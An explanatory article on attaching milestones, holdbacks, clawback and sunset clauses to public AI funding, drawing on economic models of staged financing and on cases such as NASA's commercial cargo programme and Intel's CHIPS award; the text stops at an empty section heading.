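# Sunset clauses and milestone-linked payments in public funding for AI

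## How public funding is made conditional

Conditional funding is public money that a government pays, or keeps paying, only if a stated condition is met. Some conditions apply to the recipient, as when a laboratory gets its next payment only once it has a working prototype. Others apply to the government. For example, a programme may close on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. Space, energy, defence, health and aid agencies have used such conditions for decades. Governments pay for a lot of AI work, from university research to national computing centres, and conditions on that money let them influence how safely the work proceeds without passing a law that covers every developer.

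The US federal government alone spends roughly $150 billion a year on research and development (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026). *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, their guide for policymakers, compares fifteen ways of paying for innovation. They observe that an agency without such a guide will naturally fall back on whatever method it has always used, which is very often the grant.

### A grant paid in advance

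In a hypothetical case, a science ministry awards a university laboratory $6 million over three years to develop an AI system that helps hospitals decide which patients need urgent care, and to show that the system is safe. The ministry (the *funder*) pays the laboratory (the *recipient*) before the laboratory does the work.

Under US grant rules, as reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), agencies must pay most recipients in advance, provided the recipient has sound financial controls. Agencies usually pay in instalments that cover the recipient's immediate costs, so the timing depends on spending, not results. While the grant runs, the agency may withhold money for legitimate costs only if a statute or regulation requires it, the recipient has broken the terms of the award, or the recipient is behind on a debt to the government. If the agency withholds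 a payment over a breach, it must release the money once the recipient complies.

Suppose that after eighteen months the laboratory has spent $3 million on staff and computing, kept perfect accounts, and produced a system that misses one urgent patient in five. If the award only required it to do the research, it has not breached the terms. The ministry's best chance to reconsider comes between budget periods, because US agencies must warn recipients that funding for later periods depends on "satisfactory performance" as well as on available funds. The rules also encourage agencies to write targets into the award, but do not tie a specific sum to meeting those targets.

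Recovering the $3 million already spent is a separate problem. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, examined how the European Commission recovers money from organisations that have broken its funding rules. For money that the Commission manages directly or through partner organisations, 14 to 23 months typically passed between the funded activity and the formal demand for repayment. If the recipient did not pay, the Commission typically took another five to eight months to start enforcement. Recipients eventually settled at least 75% of the value of the demands that four large departments issued between 2014 and 2022. The losses came from recipients that had little money or were beyond the reach of enforcement. Three organisations in the Asia-Pacific region refused to comply with their grant contracts and were able to keep their advance payments because they had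 few assets and their country did not recognise European court judgments.

The auditors attributed the debts that the Commission wrote off to a lack of guarantees to call on and of later payments from which to deduct what it was owed. A funder that still holds some of the money can withhold it without going to court or depending on the debtor to be solvent. These debts also all arose from broken rules. Our laboratory has broken no rules and its results have only been disappointing, so even a fast and well-staffed recovery office would have no claim on it.

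### The parts of a conditional grant

The ministry could instead split the same $6 million grant into four *tranches*, or separately released instalments, of $1.5 million each. It would pay the first at the start so that the laboratory could hire people. Each later tranche would depend on a *milestone*, a result named in advance that the laboratory must achieve before the ministry pays. For example, the ministry might pay the second tranche once the system correctly flags at least 95% of the urgent cases in 10,000 old hospital records.

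An *indicator* is the quantity or finding that shows whether the recipient has met a condition. Here it is the percentage of urgent cases that the system flags. The *verifier* is the person or body that decides whether the recipient has met the milestone. The ministry might appoint a hospital with no stake in the project.

The US federal regulation on fixed amount awards permits several partial payments, with the size of each payment and the "milestone" that triggers it agreed beforehand and written into the award. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the recipient is paid only for meeting specific requirements, and in return the government does not review its actual costs unless the award ends early. That edition also limited the method to projects with a specific scope and enough data for a reasonable cost estimate, which suits a bridge inspection better than open-ended research.

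Paying a grant in instalments does not by itself make it conditional in this sense. In Britain, *Grant Agreements*, the government's guidance on general grants, requires every agreement to include a payment schedule and performance monitoring, but the schedule can follow either spending or results. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the handbook for British departments, advises paying large sums of general support to public bodies in instalments that match the body's spending pattern, so that idle cash does not build up in its account.

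A *holdback* is a share of the money that the funder keeps until the project finishes or passes a later check. For example, the ministry might pay only $900,000 of the last tranche and keep $600,000 until the system has run in three hospitals for a year without a serious error. Grant recipients often hold back money from their own building contractors too, and US agencies will not reimburse a recipient for money it is still withholding.

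*Clawback* is the recovery of money already paid. For instance, if the laboratory sold the computers it had bought with the grant, the ministry could demand the proceeds. HM Treasury treats clawback as a standard condition where a grant pays for an asset, and it usually works through a legal claim on that asset. The Treasury is less insistent on clawback for research, where successful completion of the work may be a sufficient return. Clawback is also less practical for AI research because most of the budget goes on salaries and computing time, which leave nothing to repossess. A trained model might be an exception, since the Treasury's list of assets worth protecting includes intellectual property and databases.

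A *sunset clause* ends a law, power or programme on a set date unless someone renews it. For example, the act that set up the ministry's AI programme might lapse at the end of 2030 unless parliament votes to extend it. A *reversion rule*, also set in advance, changes funding or permission when a condition is not met or when nobody makes a decision. Under the grant, for example, payments could pause and the system could stay out of hospitals if the verifier has not ruled within 60 days of receiving the laboratory's evidence.

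### Who has to act

Milestones and sunset clauses can both stop funding, but laboratories are responsible for meeting milestones, while legislators must vote to keep a programme going past its sunset date. A laboratory that misses a milestone loses a tranche, and the other laboratories in the programme carry on. If too few legislators vote for renewal, the whole programme ends, even if every laboratory has done excellent work.

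Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that a stopgap act the president signed on September 2 funds US federal agencies at 2026 levels only until December 11, 2026. Only Congress can extend that funding, however well grant recipients perform.

The same act temporarily blocks a proposed rewrite of the federal grant rules that could affect how well meeting a milestone protects a recipient's funding. The White House budget office and 41 agencies proposed the rewrite on May 29, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes one of its provisions in *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. The provision would let an agency end an award, as far as the law permits, whenever ending it is in the agency's interest, including when the agency's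 priorities have changed since it made the award.

A milestone commits the laboratory to deliver and the ministry to pay once it does. A funder that can terminate at will keeps its leverage over the recipient but is no longer bound to pay. Economists call this danger the hold-up problem, in which people who expect to lose the reward after doing the work put less into it. Clancy and colleagues raise the problem for vague targets, where a funder can save money by declaring that the recipient fell short and a court would struggle to rule otherwise. In their example, "work to improve pandemic preparedness" is specific enough for a grant that pays for effort, but a contract that pays for success needs something closer to a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. The same reasoning seems to apply when the funder can terminate at will, however precise the target.

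### Paying for work and paying for results

Funding can pay for work, which is called "push" funding, or for results, which is called "pull" funding. A research grant is push, while a prize is pull. A contract that pays on milestones is also pull under the definition from the University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator, given in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Market Shaping*. One well-known pull scheme was a $1.5 billion commitment to subsidise future purchases of a pneumococcal vaccine for developing countries. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for More Pull Financing* puts the number of lives saved by that vaccine at about half a million. It also cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, which combined push and pull. Our laboratory's redrafted grant also combines the two, with a first tranche that pays for work and three more that pay for results.

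Taxpayers pay for failure under push funding, such as grants, while the losing teams pay for it under pull funding, such as prizes. Prizes therefore give teams strong reasons to work hard and deter those that privately doubt they can succeed. But teams must finance themselves until the payment arrives, and private borrowers pay higher interest than governments do. Clancy and colleagues warn that a prize can lower the chance of anyone succeeding because, although each team that enters tries harder, too few can afford to enter. Milestone payments reduce this problem because teams receive some money along the way and find it easier to attract private investors once they have passed an official milestone.

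Pull funding also requires the funder to describe success before the work starts, which is hard to do for AI safety. Clancy and colleagues ask whether the policymaker can articulate the problem, specify a solution that someone could verify, and pick out capable teams. Milestone payments are an option only if the policymaker can specify such a solution. AI safety is their example of a problem that doesn't meet this condition. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks, they write, and still be unable to specify what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. In that situation they favour research contracts, joint ventures and programmes in which an expert manager steers a set of projects, all of which pay for honest attempts whether or not they succeed.

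Taken strictly, that would rule out milestone payments for AI safety. But the paper treats the answers as yes or no only to keep the framework manageable, and says that in practice they are matters of degree. A ministry that cannot define "safe" can still define and pay for milestones such as "flags 95% of urgent cases" or "has repaired the faults that outside testers found". These are narrower than safety, and the difficulty is then judging how much narrower.

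### Four choices in every scheme

Any funder that ties money to a condition has to settle what to measure, who judges the result, how much money depends on it, and what happens if nobody decides.

Goodhart's law complicates the choice of measure. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, public league tables in England ranked schools by the share of pupils who reached grade C or better in national exams at sixteen, and schools responded by concentrating on pupils at the border between D and C. The share could rise while becoming a worse guide for parents to how well the school taught everyone else. The laboratory's 95% target has the same weakness, since a system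 that marks nearly every patient as urgent would meet it.

The laboratory, ministry officials or an outside assessor could judge whether a milestone has been met. The laboratory knows its system best but also has the most to gain from a pass. Ministry officials may have a project of their own to defend. An outside assessor is freer to fail the laboratory but needs access, expertise and funding.

Tying too little or too much money to a safety milestone can cause problems. If only $60,000 of the $6 million depends on safety, a busy laboratory may decide to forgo that money. If the full sum does, a team that narrowly misses the target at 94% faces closure and has a strong incentive to find a more lenient way to measure its results.

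Funding decisions may not be made on time, because verifiers run late and ministers avoid awkward rulings. A reversion rule sets what happens to payments until a decision is made, and this default outcome, the *reversion point*, determines who benefits from delay. If payments continue until somebody objects, a laboratory with a failing system gains from every postponed meeting. If payments stop until somebody approves, a slow official can bankrupt a laboratory that met its target on time.

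### What counts as an AI safety indicator

An AI safety indicator is any quantity or finding people use to judge how safe an AI system is or how safely its developer behaves. The term covers very different kinds of evidence.

Test scores are the simplest kind of evidence. Testers give the system a fixed set of tasks or questions and count the outcomes, such as how often it refuses requests for help building a weapon. Red-team findings come from people who deliberately attack a system to discover how it fails. They might find, for example, that wording a question a certain way makes a hospital's AI system reveal another patient's records. Incident counts record harm and near misses in real use, such as cases where a hospital sent urgent patients home on the system's advice.

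Security and governance practices concern the organisation more than the software. A verifier might ask who can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or whether anyone outside the development team has the power to stop a release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The laboratory would have to argue, for example, that its system is safe in wards where a nurse reviews every decision, and support that claim with trial results.

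Test scores, incident counts and red-team results are all imperfect proxies for safety, and they suit different parts of a grant. A test score can release an early tranche, because testers can produce one before anyone uses the system. Incident counts exist only after use has begun, so they suit a payment held back until then. A red-team milestone can require only that the laboratory complete an independent exercise, which is easy to verify and pays for the work whatever it finds. It can instead require that the exercise produce no serious findings, which is closer to what the ministry wants but gives the laboratory a reason to hire a lenient red team.

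## Paying in stages

A funder that pays in stages can stop before it has spent everything. To see what that option is worth, suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 30% chance of producing something worth $250 million. If the funder pays the full sum at the start, it can expect to get back $75 million on average, a loss of $25 million, so it should turn the project down.

Now suppose the first $20 million pays for a test that shows, without error, whether the project will succeed, and the funder releases the other $80 million only after a good result. The result is bad seven times in ten, and the funder loses $20 million. It is good three times in ten, and the funder spends the full $100 million and comes out $150 million ahead. The average gain is 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 20, or $31 million. The odds and the prize are the same as before, so the whole $56 million improvement comes from keeping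 the $80 million in the seven cases out of ten where the project would have failed.

The project can be worth funding even if the test is expensive. If the test uses the first *t* million of the budget, the project is worth 45 − 0.7*t* million on average, which stays positive until the test costs about $64 million. But every million spent before the test lowers that average by $700,000, so the funder should put cheap and revealing work first. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* gives a prototype as the typical example in venture capital. Real tests are sometimes wrong, which reduces the gain, and funders do not always stop when a project fails its test.

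Splitting a project can also slow it down. *Split project* gives the example of a biotech firm that can either try for a finished drug in one step or look for a key compound first and then refine the formula. The staged route offers a checkpoint but needs two breakthroughs instead of one. In Kim and Taylor's (2025) model in *Execution vs. Training under Endogenous Deadlines*, the simpler direct route becomes more attractive as time runs short.

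### Rewards and deadlines

The arithmetic above treats a project's success as a matter of chance that effort cannot change. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) instead assumes that everyone knows the project is good, but that the funder cannot see whether the recipient is working on it.

In an illustration of their model, a ministry pays a laboratory's running costs of $2 million a year to develop a system that would be worth $20 million to the ministry. If the laboratory works in earnest, success could come at any moment and takes two years on average. The laboratory could instead quietly spend the money on a pet project, which is worth $1 million a year to it and brings the system no closer. The ministry can only promise a reward for success and set a date when funding stops.

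The smallest reward that keeps the laboratory working must cover two losses. Finishing ends the laboratory's funding, and with it the chance to coast until the deadline at $1 million a year. The laboratory also gives up its pet project while it works, a loss of $2 million over an average of two years. With three years left, the two losses total $5 million, so the reward must be at least that much. At the deadline only the second loss remains, so the reward can fall to $2 million.

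The same reasoning applies to the size of a tranche. If success takes four years on average instead of two, the minimum tranche at the deadline doubles to $4 million, so a small payment for a hard milestone does little to change behaviour. Better auditing makes money harder to divert, so the funder can offer less.

A deadline keeps the reward affordable. Without one, the laboratory could coast for ever and no finite reward would tempt it to finish. A later deadline makes success more likely, but every extra year adds $1 million to what the laboratory can expect to take from the ministry. Green and Taylor's formula for the best deadline balances the two:

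*T* = (1/λ) × ln((λΠ − *c*)/φ)

Here λ is the rate of success per year of honest work (0.5), Π is the value of the finished system ($20 million), *c* is the yearly running cost ($2 million) and φ is the yearly value of diverted money ($1 million). The best deadline is about 4.2 years, by which time the laboratory has succeeded with probability 87.5%. In the remaining one case in eight, the ministry shuts down a project that is still worth funding, because otherwise the laboratory would have no reason to take the deadline seriously. If better auditing halves the value of diverted money, the best deadline rises to about 5.5 years.

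In the $100 million example, by contrast, the funder stops because it has learned that the project is bad. A real funder usually faces both problems at once. When a laboratory misses a deadline, the ministry may not know whether the idea was poor, the staff made too little effort or the team had bad luck.

*Informative Milestones in Experimentation* notes that related studies of staged projects with a single recipient, including Green and Taylor's, find that the funder should pay no rewards until the project is finished. Money promised for the finished project motivates work on every stage, so it does more than the same amount paid for the first stage alone. But in Green and Taylor's model, the funder pays the running costs during the project. A small company that has to cover its own costs may not survive until the final payment.

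### Polishing the next test

A recipient that fears losing its funding has a reason to work on whatever the funder will look at next. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, analyse this problem in venture capital. The investor pays for one stage, looks at the early results and decides whether to abandon the project. The entrepreneur wants the project to continue, so has an incentive to make the short-term results look better than they are. Cornelli and Yosha call this window dressing. In an earlier version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they conclude that an entrepreneur financed by an ordinary mix of debt and equity will always do it.

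Staging is valuable because the funder can stop paying, but this also gives our hospital laboratory a reason to distort the evidence. It could spend the last three months before its 95% test fitting the system to the quirks of the old records instead of fixing faults that would appear only on a busy ward.

To discourage companies from inflating their results, Cornelli and Yosha propose a security that the investor can convert into shares. Inflated results make the investor less likely to stop funding the company, but more likely to convert and take a large part of it. With the right terms, the risk of conversion removes the incentive to inflate. A ministry usually can't take shares under a public grant. It could create a similar deterrent by raising the next target after a very good score, though that would also penalise a laboratory whose good score was honest.

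### When to believe a progress report

Sometimes the funder has nothing to test and must ask the recipient how the work is going. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports. Even so, they find that a funder does better by asking, as long as it chooses carefully how to respond to each answer.

Suppose the laboratory's system now needs two breakthroughs, each taking two years on average. The ministry can see the finished system, but only the laboratory knows when it has made the first breakthrough. Under a single final deadline, a laboratory that has made one breakthrough has a 39% chance of finishing in the last year, while one that has made none has a 9% chance. With ten weeks left, those chances are about 10% and 0.5%. The gain from coasting shrinks in proportion to the time left, but the chance of making two breakthroughs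 shrinks much faster. At some point, a laboratory that has not made its first breakthrough will "run out of steam", as Green and Taylor put it, and coast until the deadline.

An interim deadline would solve this if the ministry could check the first breakthrough. If it cannot, a laboratory with nothing to show will claim success and then coast. If a laboratory admits failure, the ministry could pay it what it would have gained by coasting, so that it has no reason to lie. That would cost $1 million for each remaining year, compared with $2 million a year to keep funding a laboratory that has given up.

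Green and Taylor's best contract goes further and keeps the laboratory at work. With the numbers above, it runs as follows:

1. For about two years and nine months, the ministry guarantees funding and asks for no report.
2. It then asks whether the laboratory has made the first breakthrough. If the answer is yes, the laboratory gets about three years and one month to finish, after which funding stops for good.
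3. If the answer is no, the laboratory goes on probation. It keeps its funding, but the ministry may end the project at random at any moment, at a rate that allows another three years and one month on average.
4. A laboratory that reports its breakthrough while on probation gets three years and one month from that day to finish.

A laboratory with no breakthrough gains nothing by falsely reporting one. The lie would let it draw funding without working for three years and one month, but it could do the same on probation for an equal time, on average, by telling the truth. The reward for finishing is just large enough to make honest work as attractive as either option. A laboratory that has made the breakthrough needs only one more, so it prefers a guaranteed period of funding to the risk of sudden closure.

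Requiring a little paperwork also helps. If a formal report costs the laboratory $50,000 in time and trouble, the ministry can allow about eighteen more days for the second stage without making it worthwhile to lie. A laboratory that lies always bears this cost, whereas an honest one that finishes early never has to file the report. Green and Taylor also find that the funder gains if the first stage is moderately harder than the second.

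All this depends on two strong assumptions. The ministry must be able to recognise the finished product, because the laboratory earns its reward only when the product is finished. It must also be willing to close a promising project at random. Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly does this. The nearest equivalent they see is vague warnings, such as the US National Institutes of Health telling grantees that a very late report puts their funding at risk. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that suffer setbacks near the end, where the best policy is again to choose at random between cancelling the project and giving it more time. A sponsor that cannot commit to choosing at random gives the project more time.

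### NASA's commercial cargo programme

NASA used staged payments on a large scale in its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme, which ran from 2006 to 2013. The Space Shuttle was due to retire, and NASA wanted private companies to carry supplies to the International Space Station. The fullest account is NASA's own history, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), which is favourable to the programme but covers the disputes in detail.

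NASA set aside $500 million, far too little to develop several spacecraft, so the companies had to invest their own money too. In August 2006 it signed a $278 million agreement with SpaceX, which then had fewer than 100 people, and a $207 million agreement with Rocketplane Kistler. Each agreement listed milestones about three months apart, with a fixed payment for each. NASA paid only after a company completed a milestone, and the company covered any cost overrun. NASA's staff arranged for the money to arrive within three days of approval so that small firms would not have a long wait.

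NASA's ordinary contracts often let the government end the work whenever it likes, which exposes companies to the hold-up problem. Under COTS, however, NASA could end an agreement only by mutual consent, if the company missed its milestones, or for reasons outside NASA's control, such as Congress withholding the money. Private investors could therefore treat the promised payments as fairly secure.

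Some early milestones were financial. A company had to show by a certain date that it had raised its share of the capital, which gave NASA what Hackler calls an "exit ramp" before the expensive work began. These milestones also let NASA take a bigger risk at the start. It knew Rocketplane Kistler had a strong design but weak finances, and chose it over a rival partly because these milestones limited what NASA could lose.

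Rocketplane Kistler passed its first two technical reviews on schedule and raised its first $40 million a month late. It then asked, on its bank's advice, to combine the next two rounds of fundraising, and NASA agreed to a single target of $500 million by May 2007. The company had found $300 million by July, after an extension. NASA gave notice in September and ended the agreement on October 18, having paid out $32.1 million of the $207 million. Four days later, it opened a new competition for most of the remaining money. Orbital Sciences, an established rocket maker that could pay its share from its own funds, won $170 million in February 2008.

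This is an example of the option from the $100 million example, but the test was far from perfect. Rocketplane Kistler argued that investors had stayed away because NASA would not promise to buy any flights. In April 2007, while the company was looking for money, NASA also extended its contract for Russian cargo and crew flights by $719 million. The milestone measured investors' confidence in NASA as a customer as well as in the company.

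The two remaining companies both reached the station, and both put in more than NASA paid them.

| | SpaceX | Orbital Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Original award | $278 million | $170 million |
| Added from 2011 | $118 million | $118 million |
| Total from COTS | $396 million | $288 million |
| Company's own spending | $454 million | $590 million |
| Planned date of station demonstration | September 2009 | December 2010 |
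| Actual date | May 2012 | September 2013 |

Other public money for Orbital's launch site brings the government's share of its system to $425 million. The companies had reason to spend so much because they owned their rockets, kept most of the intellectual property and could sell launches to others. In December 2008, before either had flown to the station, NASA also signed delivery contracts worth $1.6 billion with SpaceX and $1.9 billion with Orbital. NASA's Office of Inspector General puts a second round of cargo contracts, from 2016, at up to $14 billion. Without a large customer for the finished system, a milestone scheme would probably have attracted much less private money.

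Both companies ran more than two and a half years late. NASA had expected delays, and SpaceX's agreement did not specify what would happen if the company was late. NASA's managers decided to continue as long as a company was making technical progress and had a sound plan. This resembles Green and Taylor's soft deadline, except that NASA's engineers could inspect the hardware and did not have to rely on the company's word.

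Hackler reports that in June 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, commended the programme for its low overheads, its handling of risks and its adherence to fixed-price milestone payments. Neither company had yet flown a COTS mission, so the GAO was judging the programme's management rather than its flight results. In 2013, NASA's outside safety panel called the programme "extremely successful", but said that fixed-price agreements alone did not explain the result. It also credited good managers, well-qualified technical staff and the right amount of information from the companies.

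The size of the savings is less certain. A NASA cost model estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the agency's usual way would have cost between $443 million and about $4 billion. The actual cost was about $400 million, a tenth of the upper estimate but only slightly below the lower one. Fixed prices also worked less smoothly when NASA moved on to carrying astronauts. It awarded fixed-price contracts to Boeing and SpaceX in 2014, and the inspector general's later report on them is titled *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*.

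The visibility of its main results helped COTS most. Anyone could tell whether an engine had fired. When an astronaut caught SpaceX's Dragon capsule with the space station's robotic arm on May 25, 2012, nobody could dispute that it had arrived. A company could hardly make such a result look good without building a spacecraft that worked. SpaceX's agreement eventually had 40 milestones, according to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013), and the less visible ones took more effort to judge. For a major design review, NASA's experts might submit as many as 600 comments, which staff had to sort before the company answered them.

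Even a milestone about hardware could go wrong if it described a step instead of a result. Orbital was to be paid for finishing the assembly of its rocket's first stage, but it later changed the order of work and attached parts of the second stage before the first was complete. NASA's project executive wondered whether to pay early or make Orbital take the rocket apart to satisfy the wording. NASA's staff inspected the half-built rocket, confirmed that the company had the missing parts and accepted that as completion. *Venture Capital Finance* (Repullo and Suarez, 2003) finds a similar divide in theory. The parties can settle the terms of later stages in advance if they can verify the conditions for continuing; otherwise they sign a contract for the start and renegotiate.

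Safety tests were harder to fund than delivery. To fit the original budget, NASA and SpaceX had dropped several tests that SpaceX proposed, including a test of the spacecraft in a vacuum at extreme temperatures. Orbital had also wanted a trial launch of its rocket before the flight to the station, but there was no money for it. NASA paid for these tests only after Congress added $300 million in 2011, when the station already depended on the two companies.

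The station's managers also had rules for any vehicle that came within 660 feet, to protect the crew from a collision. These rules applied regardless of the payment schedule, and a separate NASA office enforced them. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, recalled that there were hundreds of requirements, perhaps a thousand, and that the two sides spent years discussing how to prove the spacecraft met them.

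## Whether funders stop paying when milestones are missed

Staged payments save money only if the funder stops paying after a bad result. In the $100 million example, a failed project was worth nothing, so stopping was easy. More often, a project that misses a milestone is late or mediocre but still worth something, and the funder cannot recover what it has already spent. Finishing the project can then look like better value than stopping, even if the funder would never have started it had it known this at the outset.

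Economists call this problem the *soft budget constraint*, a term from the Hungarian economist János Kornai. Writing in 1979 and 1980 about socialist economies, Kornai observed that firms gave little attention to profit because they expected the state to cover their losses. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) notes that economists now apply the idea to market economies too. Most early explanations were political. For example, a government might rescue a factory to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that even a funder interested only in its own return can have the same problem.

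### Why finishing a poor project can look sensible

The following numbers illustrate their model. A good project takes one stage, costs $10 million and returns $15 million. A poor project takes two stages, costs $20 million and returns $12 million on average, after the cost of supervising it. The team knows which kind it has, but the funder finds out only after paying for the first stage.

A poor project costs $20 million and returns $12 million, so it loses $8 million overall. But once the funder has spent the first $10 million, spending the other $10 million to finish leaves it $2 million better off than stopping and getting nothing. Even if the funder promised to stop, both sides would by then rather continue.

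The team can work this out before it applies. Suppose finishing a project is worth $1 million to the team in pay and reputation, while losing its funding halfway would cost it $500,000. A team with a poor project will apply if it expects a second payment and stay away if it expects the funder to stop. Once poor projects make up more than about 38% of applications, the funder loses money on average and should fund nobody, including teams with good projects. Threatening to punish the team may not help, because the funder needs the same people to finish the work.

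Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the problem is worse for a funder that cares about the whole of society, as a ministry should. Such a funder counts the team's $1 million as a benefit along with its own return, which gives it another reason to keep funding the project.

### How an energy research agency manages its projects

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, funds risky energy research and expects some of it to fail. Congress instructed it to end or restructure projects quickly if they miss their milestones, according to *INSIGHT ISSUE 2* (2022), a magazine from the cable manufacturer Prysmian.

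Every quarter, ARPA-E rates each milestone, and each project as a whole, by colour. A green milestone is complete, with all its requirements met. A yellow project is behind schedule and may have run into problems. In a presentation to recipients, ARPA-E (2024) warned that the ratings are its own view and do not always match recipients' self-assessments.

ARPA-E's programme directors, the technical experts who run each group of projects, largely decide what to do next. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) says they have wide autonomy, and Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that they can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

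Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal data to study how staff use this power. Staff can abandon a project, or shrink or expand its budget or timeline. The study found that staff change projects often, especially the timelines, and that they respond more to poor performance than to strong performance.

This is good evidence that ARPA-E's staff act on bad news, but weaker evidence that they stop paying, because a new timeline can also give a struggling team more time. Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with a reduced budget or a shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size. The directors may have correctly picked out the weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted the work. The comparison cannot show what those projects would have achieved with their full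 funding.

It is also hard to tell how much the directors' discretion contributed, because they all have similar powers, which leaves no comparison group within the agency. Discretion lets directors act quickly, and a director with a whole portfolio can lose one project and still have others. But in the model that Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe, directors both select and manage projects, so the person deciding whether to stop a project may be the one who chose it. Britain's research agency ARIA, which also relies on programme directors, has cancelled an AI award.

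### The Intel award

Milestones can also disappear without anyone having missed one. In November 2024 the US Department of Commerce awarded the chipmaker Intel up to $7.865 billion for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises US chip manufacturing. According to the department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Intel*, payment would depend on construction, technology, production and commercial milestones. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and U.S. ink funding contract* reports that the original plan was for up to $8.5 billion, before Intel made changes that included postponing its Ohio site by several years.

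Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) set a maximum for each group of factories, from $500 million in New Mexico to $3.94 billion in Arizona, and capped the share of that maximum each milestone could release. Intel could claim a payment only after completing the milestone and before a final cut-off date, and it needed invoices showing that it had already spent at least the amount of the payment on the project. The Commerce Department could demand money back if Intel failed to finish a project by a set date, but it could also waive a payment's conditions in writing.

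Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration put the rest of its award on hold to renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). The two sides signed a new deal on August 22. The government would pay $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, or about 10% of the company, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator. Of that money, $5.7 billion was left in the award and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a separate programme that supplies secure chips to the military.

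Five days later, Commerce removed the milestones. The changes appear in a second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the events of August 27.

| | Award of November 2024 | After August 27, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Intel had to show | Completed milestones and invoices | $7.865 billion of eligible spending so far |
| When it got the money | After each milestone | The remaining $5.695 billion at once |
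| What the government could gain | A share of the projects' cash flow above a threshold | Shares in Intel |

The spending requirement equals the full value of the original award. Intel could therefore collect every remaining dollar by showing that it had spent enough, and payment no longer depended on whether its factories reached their production targets. Commerce can still demand repayment if Intel breaks the remaining rules, but these mainly restrict how it uses the money and its dealings with certain foreign countries and companies. Notebookcheck reported that officials also planned to remove the clawback terms on money they had already paid.

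This looks more like the hold-up problem than the problem Kornai described. Intel had spent billions on the projects expecting the grants, and the government then asked for part of the company before it would release the rest of the grants. Neither of Intel's filings on the deal mentions a missed milestone, and the government was not rescuing a failing project.

Documents from a shareholder's lawsuit support that reading. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026), which describes WIRED's reporting on the documents. The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse but warned of consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive in their current form, and the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's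 lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

The shareholder, Richard Paisner, filed the case in Delaware on April 10, 2026, according to Justia's docket for *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. The court is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. Intel's share price has risen so much that TechSpot valued the government's stake at close to $25 billion in late November. This is a large gain for taxpayers, but it does not show whether the factories are on schedule.

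The new deal also gave the government a possible reason not to pay. Intel put 158.7 million of the shares into escrow, and the government receives one of them for every $20 it pays under Secure Enclave. If some of that money remains unpaid when the programme ends, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the corresponding shares for free. Leaving aside the value of the chips, the government gains more by not paying whenever the share price is below $40. The price was $57.40 in late November, and at that price it gains more by paying.

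### When a milestone should change

Refusing to change a milestone can also waste money. Suppose our ministry promises $1.5 million for adding safety controls to one AI model, and a year later every hospital has switched to another. If the ministry held the laboratory to the original milestone, it would be paying for useless work. NASA avoided a milder version of this mistake with Orbital's half-built rocket.

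Dewatripont and Maskin recognise that a strict funder can also deter good projects that are slow to produce returns. In an extension of their model, capable teams can choose between a quick project and a slower, more valuable one. They choose the quick one if they expect to lose their funding after the first stage.

Suppose the slower project takes two stages, costs $20 million and returns $32 million. A flexible funder gains $12 million from each capable team and loses $8 million on each poor one. A strict funder gains only $5 million from each capable team, but poor teams don't apply. The flexible funder does better on average as long as fewer than about 47% of the teams are poor. A ministry that selects its laboratories carefully can therefore be more patient than one that funds nearly everyone who applies.

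Neither the slow, valuable project nor the poor one finishes in one stage, so the funder cannot tell from the missed deadline which it has. It can ask whether it would have approved the project at the start if it had known the full cost and the likely result. It would have approved the valuable project, which costs $20 million and returns $32 million, but not the poor one, even though finishing the poor one from the halfway point would gain $2 million. The funder can then set a new milestone for the valuable project. Commerce instead removed Intel's milestones and replaced them with only a spending requirement.

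### Making the threat to stop credible

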